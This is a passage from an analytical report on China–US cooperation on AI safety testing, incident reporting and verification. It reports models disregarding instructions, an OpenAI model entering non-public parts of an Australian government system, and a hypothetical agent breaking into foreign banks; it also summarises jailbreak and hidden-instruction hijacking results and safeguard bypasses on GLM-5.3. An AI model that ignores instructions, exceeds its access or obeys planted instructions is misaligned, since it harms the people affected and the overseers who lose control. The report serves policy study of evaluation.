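The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by Zeng Yi, has been a prominent advocate of common methods. It helped lead work on the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. CAICT, several Chinese companies and the British Standards Institution also contributed. The report calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it also recommends evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds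 set in advance.

The report does not officially represent the Chinese government's views, and it does not cover military AI. It lists "information integrity" among the most pressing risks. That category could bring political content back into a shared test, because governments disagree about which information is false.

### How the United States tests Chinese models

CAISI's first major test of Chinese models compared three from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had hidden in the agents' working material. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards),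 the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also tested for political content, using 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

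The underlying rates are less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. Someone using V3.1 in English would therefore have seen only two or three more such answers per hundred than someone using an American model, and all the questions were about subjects on which the party has a position.

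CAISI repeated the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, with more questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in its DeepSeek report. If graders count only talking points, a model that refused every question about Tiananmen would look uncensored, whereas Pan and Xu's study would have detected the censorship because it counted refusals.

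The presentation of the DeepSeek results gave China reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality. The press release described a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". According to iHLS, NIST described the technical findings more cautiously, as preliminary and tied to the test conditions. A Chinese critic could also object that the questions covered only one government's narratives. But CAISI put the same questions to American models, and whether a statement about Chinese history is false doesn't depend on who checks it.

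CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, which suggests that its tests are more than propaganda. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a much better result than DeepSeek's a year earlier.

| Chinese model | Report published | Main finding | Party narratives measured? |
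|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models, and far easier to hijack | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at release, modestly better than V3.1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber skills similar to those of an American model from February | No |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain) | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models in cyberattacks | No |

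The joint British and American test of K3 went beyond written questions and single software flaws. The testers told the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the network, so the result is a better guide to what K3 could do to a small, poorly protected company than to a bank. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, more than twice K3's score.

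The three reports from May to July 2026 contain no measure of party narratives. CAISI may have shifted its testing to cyberattacks simply because Chinese models had become better at them. Its official tasks still include assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. Both countries have therefore tested for political content. A Chinese company cannot launch a chatbot in China if it gives too many prohibited answers, whereas the American measure has no pass mark and mainly serves to warn customers.

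### China's place in international testing and standards

China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, before CnAISDA existed. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of key measurement practices and open questions. Chinese evaluators can use the list, but because China is not a member, they have no say in what the network recommends and no part in its joint tests, where institutes run the same evaluation and find out why their scores differ.

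CnAISDA gave China a body that could apply to join, but the members may not want it. The American member has instructions to assess "adversary" systems and to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, so its staff would be in an awkward position if they had to develop common tests with a Chinese partner. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether CnAISDA could share results that belong to its member organisations or their clients.

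China has a firmer position in the older standards bodies. The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Chinese experts help draft the committee's standards, and China votes on them like other members. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations should manage AI responsibly. It does not specify how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, so Chinese and American companies can both comply with it without producing comparable test results on severe risks.

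China also takes part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi represented China on the advisory panel for the first full edition in January 2025. A review of published evidence is easier to join than a testing network because nobody has to hand over a model or accept a pass mark. China's record suggests it will readily discuss methods, but these bodies have not yet required it to share its own test results.

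### One model, two evaluations

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a good example because both Chinese and foreign testers have examined it. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

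Z.ai says on the download page *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. The company tested the model with researchers from two universities and several Chinese security companies. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score, and found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects.

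Foreign testers broadly agreed about the model's cyber skill. In September, CAISI assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The company, which has an interest in promoting its model, reported a similar improvement.

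There was much less agreement about safeguards. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, so a neutral laboratory should repeat the test. Both accounts could be accurate, because screening and monitoring may work only on Z.ai's own service.

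If GLM-5.3 went through a full evaluation in each country, some results would be much more useful to the other country's government than the rest.

| Test | What the two sides could send each other | Useful abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known flaws | Scores, with the tools and time the model had | Yes |
| Search for unknown flaws | Totals, but probably not the flaws themselves | Partly |
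| Help with biological weapons | Scores for both knowledge and refusals | Yes, if both sides measure both |
| Obeying a stop command | Number of failures and the exact test conditions | Yes |
| Political answers | Pass rates under each country's rules | No |

The stop-command test is the simplest to share. Testers could give an agent a long task 100 times and tell it to stop halfway through each time. If it always stopped, they could be about 95 percent confident that it would disobey in no more than 3 percent of similar cases. Both laboratories would need to use the same wording and number of attempts, but would not have to agree about politics. GLM-5.3 already warrants such a test. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and completed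 three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, in separate tests.

Political answers are different because the two sides can give the same answer opposite marks. If someone asks about June 1989 and the model says that soldiers killed many civilians, a Chinese assessor would probably mark the answer as prohibited. If the model says that the government acted correctly to restore order, an American grader would probably mark the answer as a Chinese Communist Party narrative. Training the model to do better on one test would make it do worse on the other, so neither government could learn from the other's scores whether the model was acceptable under its own rules.

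### Separating political tests from severe-risk tests

Governments could avoid this conflict by sharing only the results of common tests for severe risks, and not those of their own content tests. This exchange would not require China to defend its censorship or other countries to endorse it.

Separating safety tests from political tests looks practical. CAISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models already leave out political answers, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers severe risks without a political test. Zhang and colleagues' proposal to add dangerous-capability evaluations to model filing would put both kinds of test into one Chinese procedure, but the authorities could still record the scores separately. They would have to, because a foreign government could not tell from a combined score whether a model had failed because it was dangerous or because it gave politically unacceptable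 answers.

A more serious objection is that detailed results on dangerous capabilities are sensitive. A rival could use them to learn what a country's hackers could do with its models, and criminals could use them to choose which model to download. The flaws that GLM-5.3 found included some in Android, Windows and macOS. Chinese rules in force since 2021 forbid anyone to share details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. American agencies would be just as reluctant to give China a list of unpatched flaws. Biology results carry a similar danger, because the test questions and the best answers could help someone build a weapon.

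This objection applies to some results much more than others. The flaws in ExploitBench are already known and have patches, so a score on it reveals no new weakness. Two laboratories could also begin by running the same tests on a model whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and exchanging their scores and set-ups. Neither would disclose much about the model that the other could not discover alone, and any difference in the scores would help them improve their methods.

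Closed models, which include most of the world's most capable ones, are much harder for a foreign laboratory to test. The developer may not want the laboratory to see the model, and the laboratory may not want the developer to see its questions. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without revealing it, and such tools might eventually allow testing without either side disclosing its secrets. Until then, governments could exchange only a broad finding, such as whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, and would have to trust that the other side had tested it honestly. Separating out political content would remove an obstacle created by the party's stability aims, but military and commercial secrecy would still limit the exchange, as much on the American side as on the Chinese.

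## Agreements with the United States: dialogue, incident reports and verification

By early December 2026, China and the United States had agreed in writing on three points: people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and each government should have a channel for telling the other about AI incidents. The other agreements reported in the news are known only from one side's later statements. The two countries have not agreed to exchange test results.

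### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the only round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement. According to their separate accounts, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology industry.

The leaders got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the final decision. A commander who trusted an AI system's false report of incoming missiles and ordered a launch would not have violated it. China gave up little by agreeing, because the statement did not require it to reveal anything about its arsenal. Four months earlier, it had suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest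 at American arms sales to Taiwan.

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI safety and, according to Sheehan, agreed to open a government dialogue. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing and that chip export controls did not come up. Both accounts can be right, since the two leaders could have agreed to a dialogue without signing anything.

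AI was more prominent at the Washington summit in September. Officials had discussed it during trade consultations a few days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

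| Meeting | In both governments' texts | In one side's account only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | Each side's complaints |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing significant |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No signed text on AI | Agreement to open a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | The name "super intelligence" (United States) |
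| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No agreement on AI | "Guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions (United States) |

### One dialogue with two names

The White House calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which otherwise match almost word for word. In both, the forum is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

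Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to adopt the term. Neither the Chinese government's own text nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses it. The difference in wording is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems, but in an emergency an official could argue that an ordinary AI agent was not "super intelligence" and that nobody had to report it.

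Both governments promised a "next" exchange, so they apparently counted their September talks as the first. China's text puts the next exchange in November, and the White House said it would happen by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but China's account of that meeting does not mention the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange.

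### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, where Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, but elsewhere in the account it writes that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It could have used the same words for AI if China had wanted to announce an agreement.

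Trump described a more definite result. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report from a news aggregator, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes Trump's phrase as "joint guardrails" and notes that he gave no details. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. He could consistently want a few limits agreed with China and no international regulator, but neither country has anything to comply with until at least one guardrail is specified.

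In a television interview the next day, Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement.

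The two versions would have very different effects. For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about *any* military decision would make these guns useless by requiring a person to approve each shot, while a rule about major operations would require a person to approve only the mission. The leaders more likely meant the second version, if they discussed the matter in such detail at all.

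"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in a minute is involved but has little control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent reported, since it fits China's earlier positions, but China has not publicly committed to it.

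### China's record on military AI

China has supported general statements about military AI and avoided more detailed ones. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, it endorsed a non-binding call for responsible military use of AI, but it did not join the more specific declaration that the United States promoted that year. It also did not endorse the plan that about 60 countries backed in Seoul in September 2024. That plan mentioned human control over nuclear weapons, a principle China accepted two months later in Lima, so China probably objected to other parts of the plan or to the forum.

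China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, work without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expect. A drone that chooses its own targets but that an operator can recall would fall outside this definition. China could therefore support such a ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry other governments. The United States has opposed any binding ban.

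The party insists on absolute leadership of the armed forces, so its objection to AI that acts independently applies to weapons too. But American generals don't want a weapon that nobody can stop either, so China's support for human control is weak evidence that the party's domestic aims shape its position.

### Narrow warnings or wider governance

Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that on 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The journalist said China had long favoured a comprehensive approach with many countries, including ethical rules and procedures for human control, while the United States preferred one limited to AI safety and early warnings between particular parties. The journalist said the new arrangement looked closer to the American approach than the Chinese one, and asked whether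 it could serve as a framework for global governance.

The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not accept or reject this description. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A bilateral warning channel does not stop China from also promoting WAICO or the UN bodies.

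Michael Kratsios of the White House, who rejected central governance of AI at the UN in 2025, later wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. But the American agenda for the dialogue goes beyond early warnings. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary lists neither subject, according to EconoTimes. China has broader ambitions for global rules, but Washington has made the more specific public proposals in the bilateral forum.

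Guo also called the dialogue an integral part of a relationship of "strategic stability" with the United States. The term refers to predictable relations between rivals, not stability maintenance at home, though calm relations abroad also help the growth and employment that the party relies on. Tying the dialogue to the whole relationship means that Beijing may suspend it when relations deteriorate, which is when an incident channel is most useful. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

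### If a Chinese agent disrupted foreign banks

Neither government has published a definition of an incident, named the officials who will staff the channel or explained what should happen after an alert. Before the September summit, Washington proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. A hypothetical case shows what the channel would have to handle and how Chinese rules would affect it.

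Suppose a customer in Shanghai asks a Chinese company's agent to test some payment software. The agent, which runs on servers in China, finds a flaw in the software, uses it to break into the systems of banks in New York and Singapore, and stops them from processing transfers. An American official who sees the attack coming from Chinese addresses could reasonably suspect the Chinese state.

In 2025, China's CAC issued rules that set short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The rules apply to incidents graded "relatively major" or higher, which includes those causing direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The threshold for "major" incidents is 20 million yuan.

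| Who must tell whom | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Company to the provincial CAC office | Relatively major or worse | 4 hours |
| Provincial office to the CAC in Beijing | Major or worse | 1 more hour |
| Operator of critical infrastructure to its regulator and the police | Relatively major or worse | 1 hour |
| That regulator to the CAC and the public security ministry | Major or worse | 30 more minutes |
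| Software maker to the industry ministry | A flaw in its product | 2 days |
| China to the United States | Undefined "incident" | None published |

If the company recognises a major incident, Beijing should know within five hours, or within an hour and a half if the company runs critical infrastructure. But it isn't clear that the company would have to report. The rules define an incident by the harm to networks and data and its effect on the state, society or the economy, and the severity grades mainly reflect damage inside China. An agent that runs normally on its own servers and harms only foreign banks doesn't clearly fit this definition. A cautious company would probably report anyway, because the 2023 measures on generative AI separately require it to report illegal activity, though without a fixed deadline.

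Chinese companies might not know about the incident if the agent used an open-weight model on a server in another country. The first warning would then come from the banks, and China's most useful contribution through the channel would be to answer questions about the model.

Publishing the details would be difficult. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities generally forbid anyone to publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, which is also common practice elsewhere. Censors might also suppress discussion of the incident, especially if people in China began to worry about their own deposits. But if the developer were listed in Hong Kong, the law there would require it to promptly disclose information that could affect its share price.

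Under the 2021 rules, the company could describe the flaw to the foreign maker of the payment software, but not to the banks or to American cyber officials. The Chinese government might already have the details. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that reports sent to the industry ministry's database also reach the Ministry of State Security. American officials could therefore fear that China's spies would learn how to use the flaw to break into the banks before the banks could protect themselves.

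Two other laws restrict direct contact. The Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official permission, so the company would need approval before sending its logs to the FBI. The State Secrets Law covers secrets about defence, diplomacy, technology and criminal investigations, among other subjects. Since 2024 it has also required agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. Almost any detail of the bank incident could fall into one of these categories, so an official handling it would risk punishment for revealing too much.

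These laws would slow a warning but not prevent it, because the government can approve the release of information that a company or junior official cannot. Agencies could speed up approval by agreeing beforehand on what an alert contains. A first message might include the agent's identity, the addresses it used, the time the company stopped it, and a statement that the government had not ordered the attack. None of this would reveal the flaw or the model's political training.

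The last statement would matter most and be the hardest to believe. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An early message would be more credible than one sent after the banks had traced the addresses to China, which is a good argument for setting a deadline. The channel is only for China and the United States, so China would have to warn Singapore through diplomats or the existing contacts between Asian cyber emergency teams.

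### If the agent were American

Washington might learn about an American company's accident more slowly than Beijing would learn about a Chinese one. California gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to state officials, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Listed companies have four business days to tell investors about a cyber incident after deciding it is material. Neither rule ensures that the US official responsible for the channel with China would hear about an AI agent that had disrupted banks in Shanghai.

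American companies do have more freedom to publish. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The model entered a foreign government's system but apparently did little damage, which shows why it is hard to set a threshold for alerts. If every such event triggered an alert, serious ones might be missed, but a channel reserved for disasters might be used so rarely that people forgot how to operate it.

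The American government also keeps some software flaws secret. Its agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese bank's computer systems through a flaw that American spies were also using, American officials would have good reason to give Beijing an incomplete explanation.

### Obstacles in Washington

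The Trump administration wants to discuss safety testing with China but opposes much of the regulation that would let it make firm promises. Without a federal law requiring testing, Washington can describe what its companies do and encourage them to continue, but it could not guarantee that all of them would meet a standard agreed with Beijing. The next president could abandon an unwritten understanding without anyone's approval. A treaty could create a stronger obligation, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

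Export controls also make cooperation harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to better relations. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also called America's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could conclude that safety talks are partly a way of keeping China behind.

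Beijing has restricted the chip trade too. Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Very few had arrived by July, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, Stan reports. Bessent attributes the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own chips. Removing American controls would therefore not be enough to restore trust, because China wants to depend less on American technology even when Washington offers it.

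### Checking whether the other side complies

The agreements so far give neither government a way to verify that the other is keeping its promises. The Lima statement and the reported military understanding would be especially hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. Limits on training or releasing powerful models would be somewhat easier to verify, because training them takes many chips and a lot of electricity.

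The simplest method is a declaration. Each government could list its largest data centres, say which models it had tested and report whether any had crossed an agreed threshold. Listing chips would be a particular problem for China, because a truthful list would help Washington find the suppliers of any chips that had reached China despite American export controls. The United States would hesitate to list data centres that serve its military and intelligence agencies.

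Each country can check part of the other's declaration from outside, without permission. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws about 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment this requires. But the images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer could spread its training over several smaller sites.

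Monitoring the chips would reveal more. A chip's reply to a coded signal could show roughly where it is. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Chips could also help show what they had been used for. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would then repeat the training for one interval. If the result matched the next saved copy, the developer's record would probably be accurate.

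China has already objected to the first idea. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. The CAC's suspicion was understandable, since few governments would want their data centres to run on chips that report to a rival. A system that both countries had designed and examined would be easier to accept, but it would have to work on Chinese chips too. Shavit's method would also require access to training data, which Chinese developers filter for political content and American developers treat as trade secrets.

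Inspectors inside a data centre could compare the equipment with the declaration and examine records of how the company had used it. A Chinese cloud company's data centre may also hold police data, government files or censorship systems, so the authorities would fear that the inspectors' real aim was to see those. American companies would fear the theft of model weights worth billions of dollars.

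| Method | What it can show | China's main objection | America's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What each side admits to having | Exposes chips obtained despite export controls | Exposes military and intelligence computing |
| Satellites and power use | Size of data centres | Hard to prevent | Hard to prevent |
| Monitoring of chips | Location and possibly use | Fear of foreign backdoors | Loss of trade secrets |
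| Inspections | Equipment and records on site | Exposes government and censorship systems | Theft of model weights |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both China and the United States, offers a partial solution called "managed access". During certain inspections, the host may cover equipment, lock away papers and shut down computers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This would work less well for AI because inspectors need to examine the computers. The United States has also limited inspections under the treaty. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. China could demand the same exceptions for its data centres.

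Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold back even these. Incident alerts suit this approach because the victim can do much of the checking. If China reported that a company's AI agent had entered a New York bank's systems from certain addresses and that the company had stopped it at noon, the bank could use its own logs to confirm the addresses and the time, but not whether anyone in the Chinese government had ordered the attack.

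## Does the stability explanation hold up?

The claim that the party's concern for stability explains China's positions on AI safety cooperation depends on four premises:

1. China's leaders rank threats to social order and party rule above other threats.
2. China's binding AI rules reflect that ranking.
3. The same aims, or the agencies that pursue them, shape China's positions abroad.
4. Without those aims, China's positions abroad would be different.

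There is good evidence that concern for stability shapes Chinese leaders' priorities and domestic rules, but the evidence that it also shapes foreign policy is mixed. The evidence is weakest for the claim that China would act differently without this concern. That claim matters most, because China might have taken a position that serves stability for other reasons.

### From domestic priorities to foreign positions

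Chinese laws and speeches put political security first, but what officials give up to keep order is better evidence of their priorities. Lawfare reports that after taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Baidu's robotaxis in 2024, the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and expansion into more cities for several months. They held back one of the country's leading AI companies to calm a local dispute. Because the freeze was temporary, it shows only that officials will delay growth for the sake of order.

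The binding rules fit this ranking too, though they reflect fear of dissent more than fear of unemployment. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that CAC standards issued in the name of AI safety contain the party's existing information control practices. Companies must pass political tests before they launch a chatbot, whereas most measures to protect jobs are voluntary.

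Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, extend the argument to China's international proposals. They argue that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security", and that its proposals echo its domestic rules. As examples, they cite the proposals' language on respect for national sovereignty and political systems, the removal of algorithmic bias, and "high-quality" data. The EU's AI Act also has rules on bias and data quality, so only the language on sovereignty and political systems is good evidence for their view.

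The division of work among Chinese agencies partly supports the stability explanation. The head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and the CAC proposed China's initiative on AI agents. But the foreign ministry handles most AI diplomacy, and the commerce and science ministries drafted the export controls of October 2026.

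Nobody can observe a Chinese government without these aims, so the best available test of the last premise is to compare China with a rival that lacks them. The United States has no permanent ruling party to protect, yet it has also resisted outside rules on AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how Washington moved from governance to deregulation in 2025, the year it dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute. American officials also guard military secrets, limit foreign inspections and leave some software flaws undisclosed. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest" to guide both countries' decisions on AI safety.

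The comparison does not rule out a stability motive for China's secrecy, because similar behaviour can have different causes. It does show that secrecy and distrust of foreign inspectors are poor evidence of that motive. The stability explanation is strongest for the clearest remaining difference, which is China's insistence that each state may decide which political content is harmful and that outsiders may not object.

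### A statistical study of *anquan*

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what governments mean by AI safety. They compared American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a 15-word window through the texts one word at a time and recorded which words appeared together within it.

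Guo and Zhang used the results to calculate centrality scores, which show how well connected a word is to the others, and association scores, which show whether two words appear together more often than chance would produce. The association score for words *x* and *y* is:

log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together.

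In the Chinese texts, the word most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability" (*wending*), at 0.242. Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". They also call it a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones.

The numbers don't support such strong conclusions. "Stability" has no published centrality score because it is missing from the study's list of central Chinese terms. It appears in 135 windows, but a word normally falls within 15 successive windows, so it occurs only about nine times, compared with 196 for *anquan*.

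The published counts also imply that *anquan* appears in about 37 percent of all the Chinese windows. It appears in 95 percent of the windows containing "stability", about 2.6 times the rate expected by chance, and in all of those containing "rights and interests", 2.7 times the chance rate. "Stability" ranks higher only because the formula gives rarer pairs lower scores. One could use the same data to argue that *anquan* means protecting people's rights.

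Some of the nine uses of "stability" may not refer to social stability. For example, the 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to provide safe, stable and continuous services, where "stable" means reliable.

The super-node claim has a similar problem. *Anquan* is directly connected to 14 of the 49 other words in the Chinese network, but "safety" is exactly as well connected in the American and European networks. A word that acts as a bridge should also have high betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other words. *Anquan* has a betweenness of 0.051, far below "algorithm" (0.286) and "model" (0.161).

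Guo and Zhang's other main finding is that China governs AI as a stream of information. They base this on eigenvector centrality, which scores a word higher when it is connected to other well-connected words. The top Chinese terms are "generation and synthesis" (0.484), "label" (0.460), "content" (0.421) and "add" (0.402). One would expect these words in rules that require companies to add labels to generated content, such as those China issued in 2025.

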